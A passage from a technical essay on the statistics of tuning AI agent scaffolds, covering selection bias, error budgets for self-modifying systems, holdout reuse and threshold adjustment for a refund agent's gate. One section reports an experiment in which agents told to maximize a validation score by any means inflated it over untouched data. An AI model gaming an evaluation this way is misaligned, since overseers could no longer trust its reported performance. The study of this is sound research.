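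A version of the rule also saved money by stopping the search once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row, which happened after 8 or 9 trials. The strategies it selected were not clearly worse on later data than those from full searches, which used about twelve times as many trials.

### Applying the discount to scaffolds

The most useful habit to borrow from trading researchers is keeping a complete log of trials, including abandoned variants and any that an automatic optimizer scored and discarded. A developer can't reconstruct unrecorded trials later. The trial count for the discount is the number of results the developer could have chosen from. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. If a developer runs each configuration five times, picking the best average counts as 12 trials,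 while picking the best single run counts as 60.

The Sharpe ratio itself is a poor fit for outcomes that are simply right or wrong. Applied directly, the deflated version would set a threshold of 86% for the best of ten refund prompts and then require a margin of 1.645 standard errors, or another 17 points. Even 20 successes out of 20 would fail. For yes-or-no outcomes, the developer can calculate how often the best of N useless prompts would do this well:

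P = 1 − F(k − 1)ᴺ

Here k is the winner's number of successes, and F(k − 1) is the probability that a single useless prompt gets fewer than k. With ten useless prompts and a known true rate of 70%, the best one gets at least 17 successes in 20 68% of the time, at least 18 30% of the time, at least 19 7% of the time, and all 20 only 0.8% of the time. To keep the error rate at or below 5%, a developer should therefore accept only a perfect score. Developers can't manipulate this calculation by adding mediocre prompts, because it bases the noise on the number of outcomes instead of the spread of the scores, and every extra prompt makes the test stricter.

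The discount should be smaller when similar variants are tested on the same data. Backtested strategies all trade on the same past days, so near-copies tend to get lucky together, and 100 of them offer fewer than 100 chances of a lucky winner. The same is true of prompts replayed on the same requests. In the earlier example, repeated replays of the same 20 requests varied by only 5 points, so the best of ten identical prompts would score about 78% instead of 86%. When each prompt handles different live requests, even near-copies have independent luck, so the full discount applies.

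Cross-validation transfers less well. It needs results from every variant on the same cases or over the same periods, so it doesn't work for prompts that a developer tries one after another on live requests. As Xu and colleagues point out, a prompt revised in response to later feedback also can't be replayed on earlier cases as if it had existed then. Splitting 20 outcomes in half would leave ten in each, with a standard error of 14 points, so the ranking in both halves would be mostly luck.

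The refund developer can avoid the discount by using one week's outcomes to pick the best of the ten prompts and the next week's outcomes to compare that prompt with the incumbent.

### Shrinking scores toward the average

Variants usually do differ somewhat, and the developer may want to estimate how good the winner really is. Shrinkage moves each observed score toward the average of the group. If the average is m, and an observed score is x, the estimate is

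m + B(x − m), with B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the variants' true success rates and σ is the standard error of each score. B is the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences.

Suppose the ten prompts' true rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 outcomes each, σ² is 0.0105 and τ² is 0.0025, so B is 0.0025/0.013 ≈ 0.19. If the best prompt settled 18 of 20 requests correctly, its estimated true rate is 70 + 0.19 × 20 ≈ 74%, below its observed 90%. If each prompt had 120 outcomes, B would be 0.59, and an observed rate of 90% would give an estimate of about 82%.

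The estimate needs no further correction for picking the winner if the assumed spread is right and both the true rates and the noise roughly follow bell curves. In this example, the best of ten prompts appears about 17 points better than average but is only about 3 points better. If the developer could identify the truly best prompt, the gain would be nearly 8 points. Trying ten prompts still helps, but the shop needs ten weeks of requests to gain those 3 points.

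The developer can estimate B from the scores. Suppose the ten prompts correctly settle 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17 and 18 of their 20 requests. These counts have a variance of 7.8, while chance alone would produce 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2. The remaining 3.6 is the estimated variance from real differences between the prompts, so B is 3.6/7.8 ≈ 0.46, and the best prompt's estimated rate is about 79%. If the observed variance had been 4.2 or less, B would be zero and every prompt's estimated rate would be the group average of 70%.

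An estimate of B from ten scores is very rough. Ten identical prompts would produce counts this spread out about one time in twenty. If earlier experience suggests that prompts rarely differ by more than a few points, 74% is a better guess than 79%.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of variants only when they have different numbers of outcomes. Suppose one prompt settled all five requests correctly and another settled 17 of 20. With a true spread of 5 points, B is only 0.06 for the first prompt, so its estimated rate is about 72%. The second prompt's is about 73%, which makes it the slightly better choice despite its lower raw score.

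The variants also have to be broadly similar for the group average to be relevant. If nine variants reword a paragraph and the tenth repairs a broken payment tool, there is little reason to expect the repair to perform like the others, so the developer should assess it separately.

### Reporting a tuned system's score

A developer may also have to tell someone else how well a tuned agent performs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method for this called SIREN. It starts after tuning has finished and requires a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of test cases that the tuning process never used. The developer then

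1. runs every candidate on every case in the pool;
2. splits the cases at random into two halves;
3. gives each candidate a weight based on its score in one half;
4. takes the weighted average of the candidates' scores in the other half;
5. repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.

A bootstrap that randomly reweights the test cases gives a confidence interval that accounts for each case's effect on both the choice of candidates and their scores.

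The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions, with 11 models and two tuning methods. On average, the winner's ordinary score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. However, the reference value measures SIREN's own weighting rule, which gives the candidates almost equal weight at the default setting. A candidate that scores 80% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 70%. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average performance, and the best candidate may be better than that.

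Another method in the same experiments comes closer to measuring the winner's curse. It picks the top candidate on one half of the data, scores only that candidate on the other half, and averages over repeated splits. The winner's ordinary score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this estimate, so most of the 3.1-point gap probably reflects a real difference between the best candidate and the average one.

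A developer who will deploy only the winner should therefore use the repeated split with a single winner, or set SIREN to give most of the weight to the top scorer. Either choice makes the confidence interval less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with SIREN's weighting. The refund shop could use either method on stored requests, but not on live ones, because each customer deals with only one version of the agent.

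## Keeping errors in check over a long run of revisions

Discounting the best score corrects for one round of choosing, but a tuning loop has many rounds. If a developer tests twelve useless revisions, each with a 5% chance of being adopted, the chance of adopting at least one is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. *PACE*'s guarantee covers each revision separately, so it doesn't stop errors from building up across revisions.

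*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of false adoptions. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck. Each further round of testing is another chance to adopt a candidate that passed by luck. And if the developer tests a candidate on the same cases that shaped it, the candidate may work only on those cases.

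The usual corrections for multiple tests can fail when cases are reused. Suppose the refund developer tries 40 small rewordings on the same stored requests, and none has a true effect. About 20 will beat the incumbent by luck, by 0.8 standard errors on average. The developer combines all 20 in one prompt. If their measured effects are independent and add up, the combined lead is 20 × 0.8 = 16 of the original standard errors, while the standard error grows only by a factor of √20. The combined prompt therefore appears 16/√20 ≈ 3.6 standard errors better. Dividing the 5% threshold by the 41 tests (40 rewordings plus the combined prompt) requires a lead of only about 3.0 standard errors, so the combined prompt passes despite having no true effect.

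Using fresh live outcomes avoids this problem, which arises when a developer replays stored requests. A team with few outcomes has good reason to replay them.

### Sharing out an error budget

An error budget is a total allowed probability of false adoption, shared out over a series of revisions. If the developer doesn't know how many revisions there will be, the shares have to shrink fast enough that an endless series still adds up to the total. One such rule gives test number t the share

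α_t = α/[t(t + 1)]

With a budget α of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the twelfth 0.032%. The shares add up to α because 1/[t(t + 1)] equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so everything but the first term cancels.

A useless candidate wins k disagreements in a row with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. A candidate that wins every disagreement therefore needs 6 wins to pass the first test and 12 to pass the twelfth. To detect a 15-point gain with 80% power, the twelfth comparison needs about 2.3 times as many outcomes as the first, which at the refund shop means 27 weeks instead of 12. Running all twelve comparisons in a row would take about five years.

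A small team can do better by dividing the 5% equally among the comparisons it has time to run. If it can run four a year, each gets 1.25%. The fourth then gets five times its share under the shrinking rule, but the 5% guarantee covers only that year.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply an error budget to systems that modify themselves. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems with noisy results, so the statistical version accepts a test result instead. The procedure is to

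1. propose candidates and screen them on development data in any way;
2. freeze the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the measure of success and the test;
3. reserve the next share of the budget before seeing any outcomes;
4. compare the two versions on fresh cases, and adopt the candidate only if it passes at that share;
5. record the share as spent, even if the candidate failed or something interrupted the test.

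The probability of ever adopting a useless candidate is then at most the whole budget, because each useless candidate's chance of passing on fresh cases is at most the share reserved for it, and the shares add up to no more than the total. This holds whatever happened earlier and however the developer found the candidate.

New random draws from a fixed pool of cases count as fresh, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. For example, draws from 100 stored refund requests could show that a prompt handles those 100 better, but they are weaker evidence that it will handle next month's requests better.

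In one simulation, Wu and colleagues tuned a numerical program in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Adopting any candidate that looked better on eight paired cases led to at least one false adoption in 76.5% of runs. The error budget prevented all false adoptions and raised the program's final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but required about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each candidate did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations. When they set a stricter accuracy target for the program, the eight-case rule made no errors either, so the extra evaluations had no benefit.

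In four further simulations, a budget cut the share of runs with a false adoption to 0.2% or less, compared with between 3.4% and 4.0% under the plain 5% test. But it also lowered final performance in all four, because the stricter tests rejected useful changes too. Almost all the false adoptions it prevented were changes with no effect, and very few were harmful. For one modest improvement, the test's power fell from 29% at the 5% level to under 5% by the tenth attempt. This was partly due to the particular test used, but even the best possible test on the same 512 outcomes would have had at most 15% power.

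Wu and colleagues also tested two changes under these rules while training an image classifier. They adopted the first, which raised accuracy by about 12 points. They rejected the second, which had gained 0.4 points on development data but won 401 disagreements and lost 405 on the fresh draws. They now describe the positive results of their earlier learning runs as exploratory.

### Accepting a share of mistakes

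A developer who can accept a few useless revisions can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of adopted revisions that are useless. At a rate of 5%, a developer who adopts 40 revisions should expect about two to be useless. Online methods control this rate when tests arrive one at a time and nobody knows how many will follow.

One of the simplest, LOND, by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, multiplies each test's share of the budget by one plus the number of adoptions so far. If there have been two adoptions, the twelfth test gets 3 × 0.032% ≈ 0.096%, so passing it takes 11 straight wins instead of 12. After five adoptions, it takes 10. The threshold can loosen because a longer list of adoptions can contain more mistakes without the share of mistakes rising. The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent, which is plausible when each test uses fresh outcomes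 but not when tests reuse cases.

If every revision is useless, adopting even one makes the false share 100%. The false discovery rate then equals the chance of making at least one false adoption, so in this case the method limits that chance as strictly as an error budget does.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, explains that the Statistical Gödel Machine guards against even one false adoption because it treats an accepted change as irreversible. Wu and colleagues point out that a team can often restore the old version but can't recover the resources it has spent or the opportunities it missed by not taking a different path. Restoring a refund prompt takes a minute and a useless paragraph does little damage, so controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense for most wording changes. A revision that lets the agent pay out more money without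 approval deserves the stricter guarantee, since a ruinous adoption and a harmless one count equally toward the false discovery rate.

### Learning less from the cases

Stored cases take a lot of work to prepare when staff have to establish the right answer for each one. A developer can reuse them safely by limiting how much anyone learns from them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) divides the data into a training set, which the analyst can study freely, and a holdout set, which the analyst can consult only through an algorithm. For each idea, the algorithm compares the average result on the two sets. If the averages are close, it reveals only that. If they differ, it gives a noisy answer. The noise hides the influence of any single case, so the analyst can't gradually fit ideas to the holdout set. The number of ideas the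 analyst can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as not too many fail the comparison.

This works poorly for tiny sets. With 20 stored requests, each one accounts for 5 points of the success rate, and noise large enough to hide a 5-point change would also hide most real improvements.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler counting argument. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout set fits into k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, so at most 2ᵏ different candidates can come next. Suppose a test passes any given useless candidate with probability one in a million. After ten answers, at most 1,024 candidates could come next, and the chance that the test would pass any useless one among them is at most about 0.1%.

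*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the same idea to machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, the published score can improve only about 20 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden cases.

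With k submissions and n cases, the Ladder keeps the error in the best published score to at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method of releasing scores can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n). For 12 submissions and 20 cases, the Ladder's expression comes to about 0.65, or 65 points, which is too large to be useful to the refund shop.

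### Counting every possible history

In Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, whoever proposes the revisions learns only whether each candidate was adopted or rejected, not its score or its results on individual cases. Later candidates can still depend on earlier decisions, but a given history of decisions always leads to the same next candidate, whatever the test cases contain. REUSE therefore divides the error budget among all the candidates that could arise under any possible history.

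In round t, after p adoptions and with K candidates per round, each candidate gets the share

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p adoptions among the earlier rounds. The last factor accounts for which candidate won at each adoption and for the choice among the current K candidates. By default, half of δ goes to the adoption test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

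With a 5% budget and one candidate per round, the first revision gets 0.05/(2 × 2) = 1.25%, of which 0.625% goes to the test. That takes 8 straight wins among disagreements. In the twelfth round after two adoptions, C(11, 2) is 55, so

δ = 0.05/(156 × 12 × 55) ≈ 0.0000005

Half of that is about one in 4.1 million, which takes 22 straight wins. With fresh outcomes in every round and shares of 1/[t(t + 1)], the twelfth revision needs 12 straight wins, or 13 if half its share goes to a lower bound. REUSE would require 14 if the developer had adopted nothing in the first eleven rounds. Each adoption makes later ones harder because it multiplies the number of possible histories.

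In the earlier replay of 100 stored requests, the candidate won 14 disagreements and lost 4, a one-sided P value of 1.5%. That result would pass for the first revision under a budget with fresh cases, but not under REUSE. By the twelfth round, if the incumbent still failed 30 of the 100 requests, a candidate would have to fix at least 22 of them and break none. With 20 stored requests and six failures, no candidate could ever pass under REUSE, because even a perfect one would win only six disagreements.

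Reuse lets the developer test every revision on the same cases. Suppose each revision fixes 7.5% of requests and breaks 2.5%, for a 5-point gain. With about 1,350 stored requests, the twelfth test after two adoptions has 80% power, and the eleven earlier tests have more. Twelve tests with fresh requests each time would need about 6,800 in total. But the developer can't read the failures among the 1,350 stored requests, so ideas for revisions have to come from a separate set. The guarantee also assumes that the stored requests are a random sample of the ones that matter, which becomes less true as customers and products change.

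### REUSE in practice

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a machine-learning program instead of an agent's scaffold. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused a set of either 2,000 or 10,000 examples, with 30 runs for each size. The researchers then checked whether each adopted change had improved accuracy on 50,000 further examples, which they had withheld from every method.

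The table compares four of the eight rules they tried. Each cell gives the result with 2,000 examples, then with 10,000.

| Rule | Adoptions per run | False adoptions in 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of the round | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 / 71 | 7.04 / 7.19 |
| Paired test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 / 3 | 6.45 / 7.23 |
| Budget split evenly over 1,600 tests | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 | 2.35 / 6.90 |
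| REUSE | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 | 7.02 / 7.19 |

With 2,000 examples, 75 of the greedy rule's 390 adoptions (19%) were false. The other four rules also adopted whichever candidate scored highest, but most of them used a different method to choose which version to revise next. All four made between 34 and 89 false adoptions and ended with smaller gains than the greedy rule.

REUSE made no false adoptions, but the greedy rule reached almost the same final accuracy. The worst greedy adoption lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and real improvements in other rounds more than made up for such losses. The greedy rule did clearer harm to the measurement of progress. With 2,000 examples, the reused set overstated the greedy rule's final gain by 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE.

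REUSE's high final accuracy is also due in large part to a separate development set of 20,000 examples. All the methods received development scores, but only REUSE used them to screen candidates, and it submitted about four per run to the reused set. When Sun and colleagues ran a version that tested one candidate in every round, it still made no false adoptions, but only 1.0 adoption per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. A refund shop has no such development set, so it should expect results closer to those of this slower version.

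The researchers also did ten runs with a looser screen, a development set of only 500 examples, and a reused set of 10,000. With its final test, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that weren't improvements and adopted 47 that were. Without the test, it adopted six that weren't improvements, but final accuracy didn't differ significantly. The guarantee on the size of the gain is very cautious. In another ten runs, the true improvement averaged 6.4 points, while the lower bound REUSE certified averaged 0.7.

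### Testing tuned scaffolds on new tasks

Another way to check whether tuning worked is to test the final scaffold on tasks that the tuning never used. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They let a language model revise an agent's scaffold using 45 tasks, picked the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate over three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

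Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but their other results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that tuning produced little gain in the first place. Even when they tuned and tested on the same tasks, with the correct outcomes available as feedback, the average success rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Each of the 10 selection tasks was worth 10 points, so the choice between versions was very noisy, and 34 test tasks are too few to rule out an improvement of a few points.

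They also found that retrying tasks with the original scaffold was a better use of the same budget. With five attempts at each task, the success rate was 82.0% when a checker picked out a correct attempt and 72.3% when the model chose among its own attempts. The revised scaffold reached 67.4%. A developer who sees an agent improve during tuning should check how much of the improvement comes from extra attempts, which a refund agent, for example, may not get in live use.

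Tuning did much better in long games, where the agent gets detailed feedback and has to work out unfamiliar rules. On 25 games from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, letting the agent revise its own scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compared successive frames of the game. On a set of five simulation games, scores rose by 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4. In each case, the agent tuned its scaffold on the same game that produced the score. That is fine if the aim is to win that game, but it isn't evidence that the scaffold would help in another.

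Other experiments have found gains that carry over to new tasks. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, tuned scaffolds on 48 travel-planning tasks and tested them on 72 others. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the new tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.30, and a 9-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.32 to 0.44. The researchers averaged four runs for every version, treated differences below 0.035 as noise, and measured each newly adopted version again so that one lucky score couldn't affect the next round.

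The starting point probably explains much of the difference from Terminal-Bench. Before tuning, the smaller travel-planning agent often got stuck repeating itself and delivered a usable plan for only 55% of the new tasks, compared with 90% after tuning. On Terminal-Bench, strong models already did well with only a command-line tool and a short prompt. Tian and colleagues also found that tuning produced no gains with three other models.

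### Why large benchmarks survive reuse

Years of reusing the same benchmarks do not seem to have inflated machine learning results as badly as the theory of adaptive reuse suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews two large studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but most of the improvements between models carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

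Bertran and colleagues then tested AI agents that search for better models. On eight datasets, an agent tried up to several hundred ideas and received a validation score for each. Its scores on the validation set and on untouched data stayed close throughout. The researchers also tried telling the agent only whether each model beat the best so far. Performance on untouched data was as good as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

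They suggest that reuse does little harm because successful strategies are short. To test this, they had a model summarize each improvement in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The new agent matched the original within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. They argue that a strategy this short can't contain much information about the quirks of thousands of validation cases.

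This argument fails when there are only a few cases. The smallest validation sets in the study had 5,000 examples, while the refund shop produces 20 outcomes a week. The pass-or-fail results of 20 requests fit into 20 bits, and two tokens from a typical model's vocabulary can hold more than that. Even a short prompt can therefore hold more than enough information to fit 20 particular customers.

The same problem appears in the mathematics. For the yes-or-no version, allowing 50 submissions and seven improvements, the possible error at the j-th improvement is at most

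ε = √[ln(2N/δ)/(2n)]

Here n is the number of cases, N is the number of possible sequences of answers up to that point, and δ is one seventh of 5%. With 5,000 cases, the first success rate is accurate to within 2.4 points and the seventh to within 4.7. With 20 cases, the margins are 38 and 74 points. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors are smaller, but the shop gets no useful guarantee from 20 cases.

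The agents in the main experiment also couldn't read the validation cases. In another test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents full access and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For some tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to encourage memorization. The validation score exceeded the score on untouched data by more than 10% at 38 of 102 points in the search. A developer who reads the shop's failures and writes a paragraph about each has similar access to the cases, but usually isn't trying to inflate the score.

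The most direct warning comes from the earlier experiments with small reused sets. Greedy agents in *PACE* mostly adopted useless edits when no large improvement was available, and the gains in Zeng and colleagues' tuning runs almost disappeared on re-evaluation. Both results are partly due to ordinary luck in choosing the highest score, so they don't isolate the effect of reuse. But they do show that a loop that repeatedly reuses a few dozen cases can't be assumed to be as stable as a benchmark with thousands.

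## Adjusting thresholds and gates

Numbers are the easiest part of a scaffold to revise. A developer can change a gate's cut-off in seconds, and every bad outcome seems to show which way to move it. The refund agent's $100 limit looks too high after the agent pays a fraudster, and too low after staff spend a morning approving obviously valid refunds. Published advice rarely settles where the cut-off should be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls fixed rules such as "escalate after 20 iterations" brittle, and suggests that a medical agent should escalate below 90% confidence and a summarizing agent below 50%. These round numbers are illustrative, so a developer who adopts one will expect to adjust it. Because each adjustment is small, the developer may not think it needs a test.

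### Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a marble and a funnel to teach managers what such adjustments cost. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, describes the experiment. Someone drops a marble through a funnel at a target, marks where it lands, and then follows one of four rules:

1. leave the funnel alone;
2. move the funnel from its current position by the opposite of the error;
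3. place the funnel as far from the target as the marble landed, on the opposite side;
4. place the funnel over the spot where the marble last landed.

Leaving the funnel alone works best. Rule 2 doubles the variance, and under rules 3 and 4 the marble's errors grow without limit. Olsen teaches this with a toy dart gun. When the first dart lands to the right of the line, some students always tell the shooter to aim left. According to the Deming Institute, Deming called such adjustments "tampering" and credited the funnel experiment to Lloyd Nelson.

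Suppose the refund shop sets its gate's limit so that staff receive an average of six of the 20 requests each week. The number will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 2.0. One week staff receive nine, so the developer raises the limit by enough to remove three. But the extra three were due to chance, so staff should now expect an average of only three the following week.

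Correcting for the full error each week doubles the variance of the weekly error. Let a be the distance between one week's expected result and the target, and let e be that week's chance variation, with variance σ². The observed error is x = a + e. A full correction moves the setting by −x, so next week's expected distance from the target is a − x = −e. Next week's error is then the new week's chance variation minus the old week's, and its variance is 2σ². For the shop, the standard deviation rises from 2.0 to 2.9 requests.

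If the developer corrects only a fraction g of each error, next week's expected distance is a − gx = (1 − g)a − ge. After many weeks its variance V settles at a constant level, which must satisfy

V = (1 − g)²V + g²σ², so V = gσ²/(2 − g)

Adding the week's own variation gives the variance of the observed error:

σ² + gσ²/(2 − g) = 2σ²/(2 − g)

Any correction to a stable process increases its variance, but a small correction increases it only slightly. Correcting half of each error multiplies the variance by 1.33, and correcting a tenth multiplies it by 1.05.

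### When some correction pays

The calculation assumes that nothing drifts. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, MacGregor (1990) objects that this is seldom true in continuous process industries such as chemicals, where engineers have used active control with excellent results for decades.

Chen and Elsayed (2002), in *Design and Performance Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Mean Estimate*, work out the best correction for a process whose average occasionally jumps to a new level. If p is the chance of a jump in each period and τ is the standard deviation of the levels, the variance around the target is

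σ² + gσ²/(2 − g) + 2pτ² / [(2 − g)(1 − (1 − p)(1 − g))]

The table applies this to jumps that occur about once in 50 periods and are similar in size to the noise (p = 0.02 and τ = σ). Each entry is the variance as a multiple of σ².

| Fraction of each error corrected | Stable process | Process with occasional jumps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.16 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
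| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| All | 2.00 | 2.04 |

The best fraction of the error to correct here is 0.16, which cuts the variance by about 40%. Correcting the whole error is slightly worse than doing nothing, even when the process jumps.

Telling the two kinds of process apart takes a lot of data. Chen and Elsayed analysed 175 measurements of the thickness of a layer on silicon wafers. A stretch of 30 measurements showed no sign of jumps, but the full series did. A correction of 0.225 would have reduced the squared error by about 8%, though they calculated that gain on the same data they had used to choose the correction. They advise collecting at least 300 to 500 observations before deciding whether to adjust. At one count a week, that would take the shop six to ten years.

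A developer who can't wait that long can correct about a tenth of each error. In this example, doing so raises variance by 5% if the process is stable and lowers it by 38% if the process jumps. A control chart can still flag a larger shift.

When a shift has a known date, such as a switch to a new model, it makes more sense to measure again than to adjust the setting gradually. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimates how confident different models need to be before they act instead of passing a decision on. The estimates for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those for two sizes of Qwen3.5 by 25. A gate that suited one model may therefore be badly set for another, even one from the same family.

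### Fitting a cut-off to past outcomes

A developer may look back over the record and pick the cut-off that would have worked best, instead of reacting to each result. Suppose a trading agent gives each trade a confidence score, and a gate blocks trades with low scores. Each of the last 20 trades was equally likely to make or lose $1, regardless of its score. On average, the best cut-off chosen afterwards would have earned $3.11 over those trades, but any cut-off will average zero profit on future trades.

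To find the best cut-off, the developer ranks the trades from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose there are only eight, and their outcomes, in order of score, are win, win, loss, win, win, loss, loss, win. Lowering the cut-off one trade at a time gives total profits of 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 2 dollars. The best gate admits the top five trades and appears to earn $3.

If the score is uninformative, these running totals form a random walk, a sum of steps that are equally likely to go up or down. The best cut-off's profit is the walk's highest point M, which is zero if blocking everything would have been best. Let S be the total after all the trades. Once a walk has reached some level k, it is equally likely to finish above k or the same distance below it, so

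P(M ≥ k) = P(S ≥ k) + P(S > k)

Adding this up over every k from 1 upwards gives the average maximum:

E[M] = E|S| − P(S > 0)

For 20 trades, the apparent profit is $3.52 − $0.41 = $3.11, or about 16 cents per trade. With 100 trades it grows to $7.50, but that is less than 8 cents per trade. An uninformative score produces a best profit of $8 or more in about 8% of 20-trade records and $9 or more in about 4%, so a score needs a best profit of at least $9 to pass a test at the 5% level. If the developer also tries several scores, the best one needs more than $9 to pass.

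*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) gives a real example of an unstable threshold. The agent played a version of Battleship, and a gate called a language model to revise the plan when confidence fell below a threshold. In a comparison with 18 games per setting, the highest threshold won 11 games and the other three settings won 9 each. In another with 54 games per setting, the highest threshold won 29 and the setting that never called the model won 31. Chance could explain either difference, and Jung and Son cite the reversal as a reminder of how unstable small samples are.

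The surest way to check a cut-off is to try it on new outcomes. Another way to choose one is to calculate it from costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $60 on average and a staff check costs $6. If the agent is right with probability p, an automatic refund has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $60, so it is cheaper than a check whenever p is above 90%. One bad refund is no reason to move the cut-off, because it doesn't change either cost. But this method works only if the score is a reliable probability, and *Act or Escalate?* found that models often misjudge their own accuracy. Some were overconfident while a larger or smaller model from the same family was underconfident.

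### Outcomes that a gate hides

A gate also affects which outcomes the developer sees. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives two examples of this selective-labels problem. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires. The observed cases are not a random sample, because earlier decisions selected them (*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, 2026).

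Suppose the refund agent handles about five requests a week for between $50 and $100, and settles 70% of them correctly. The developer lowers the limit to $50 after any week in which the agent gets fewer than three of the five right. Even if the agent doesn't change, this has a 16% chance of happening in any one week and an 88% chance of happening within 12 weeks. Staff then take over these requests, so there are no further outcomes to show that the agent was only unlucky. An unusually good week has no such lasting effect, because outcomes from later weeks correct the impression.

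Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, and propose that it explains why people and organizations appear to avoid risk and resist change. Learners correct overestimates by trying an option again, but they avoid options that seem bad and so never discover that they have underrated them. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the result to learners who only use an option less often after a bad experience. A developer who reduces the agent's share of the larger refunds but doesn't end it will therefore still tend to underrate the agent.

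Closing off an option for good is sometimes right. In a simplified setting where nothing distinguishes one applicant from another, Wei shows that the best policy is to keep accepting until the evidence is bad enough, then stop. But five refunds are very little evidence, and the information gained from each accepted case is a reason to tolerate some bad results.

When a gate sends cases to staff, the developer can recover some of the hidden outcomes at no risk by recording what the agent would have decided and comparing that with the staff's decision. But *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) points out that an expert may supply the right answer for escalated cases while nobody checks the automatic ones. In that case, the shop would also need staff to review a random sample of the automatic refunds.

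### Letting a random share through

Neither replaying stored cases nor comparing decisions works for conversations that the agent steers. The developer can instead let the agent handle a small random share of the cases that the gate would normally block.

Suppose the gate passes 120 of a quarter's 240 conversations to the agent, which settles 102 of them correctly. Of the other 120, software picks 12 at random for the agent, which settles 6 correctly. The agent's observed success rate is 108 out of 132, or 82%, but this overstates how it would do without a gate, because it includes few of the conversations that the gate blocks. The correction is to divide each outcome by its probability of being observed, which is called inverse-probability weighting. The 102 successes count once each, and the 6 count ten times each:

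(102 × 1 + 6 × 10)/240 = 67.5%

The figure for blocked conversations is based on only 12 outcomes and has a standard error of about 14 points, so it is precise enough to show that the gate is badly wrong but not to fine-tune the gate.

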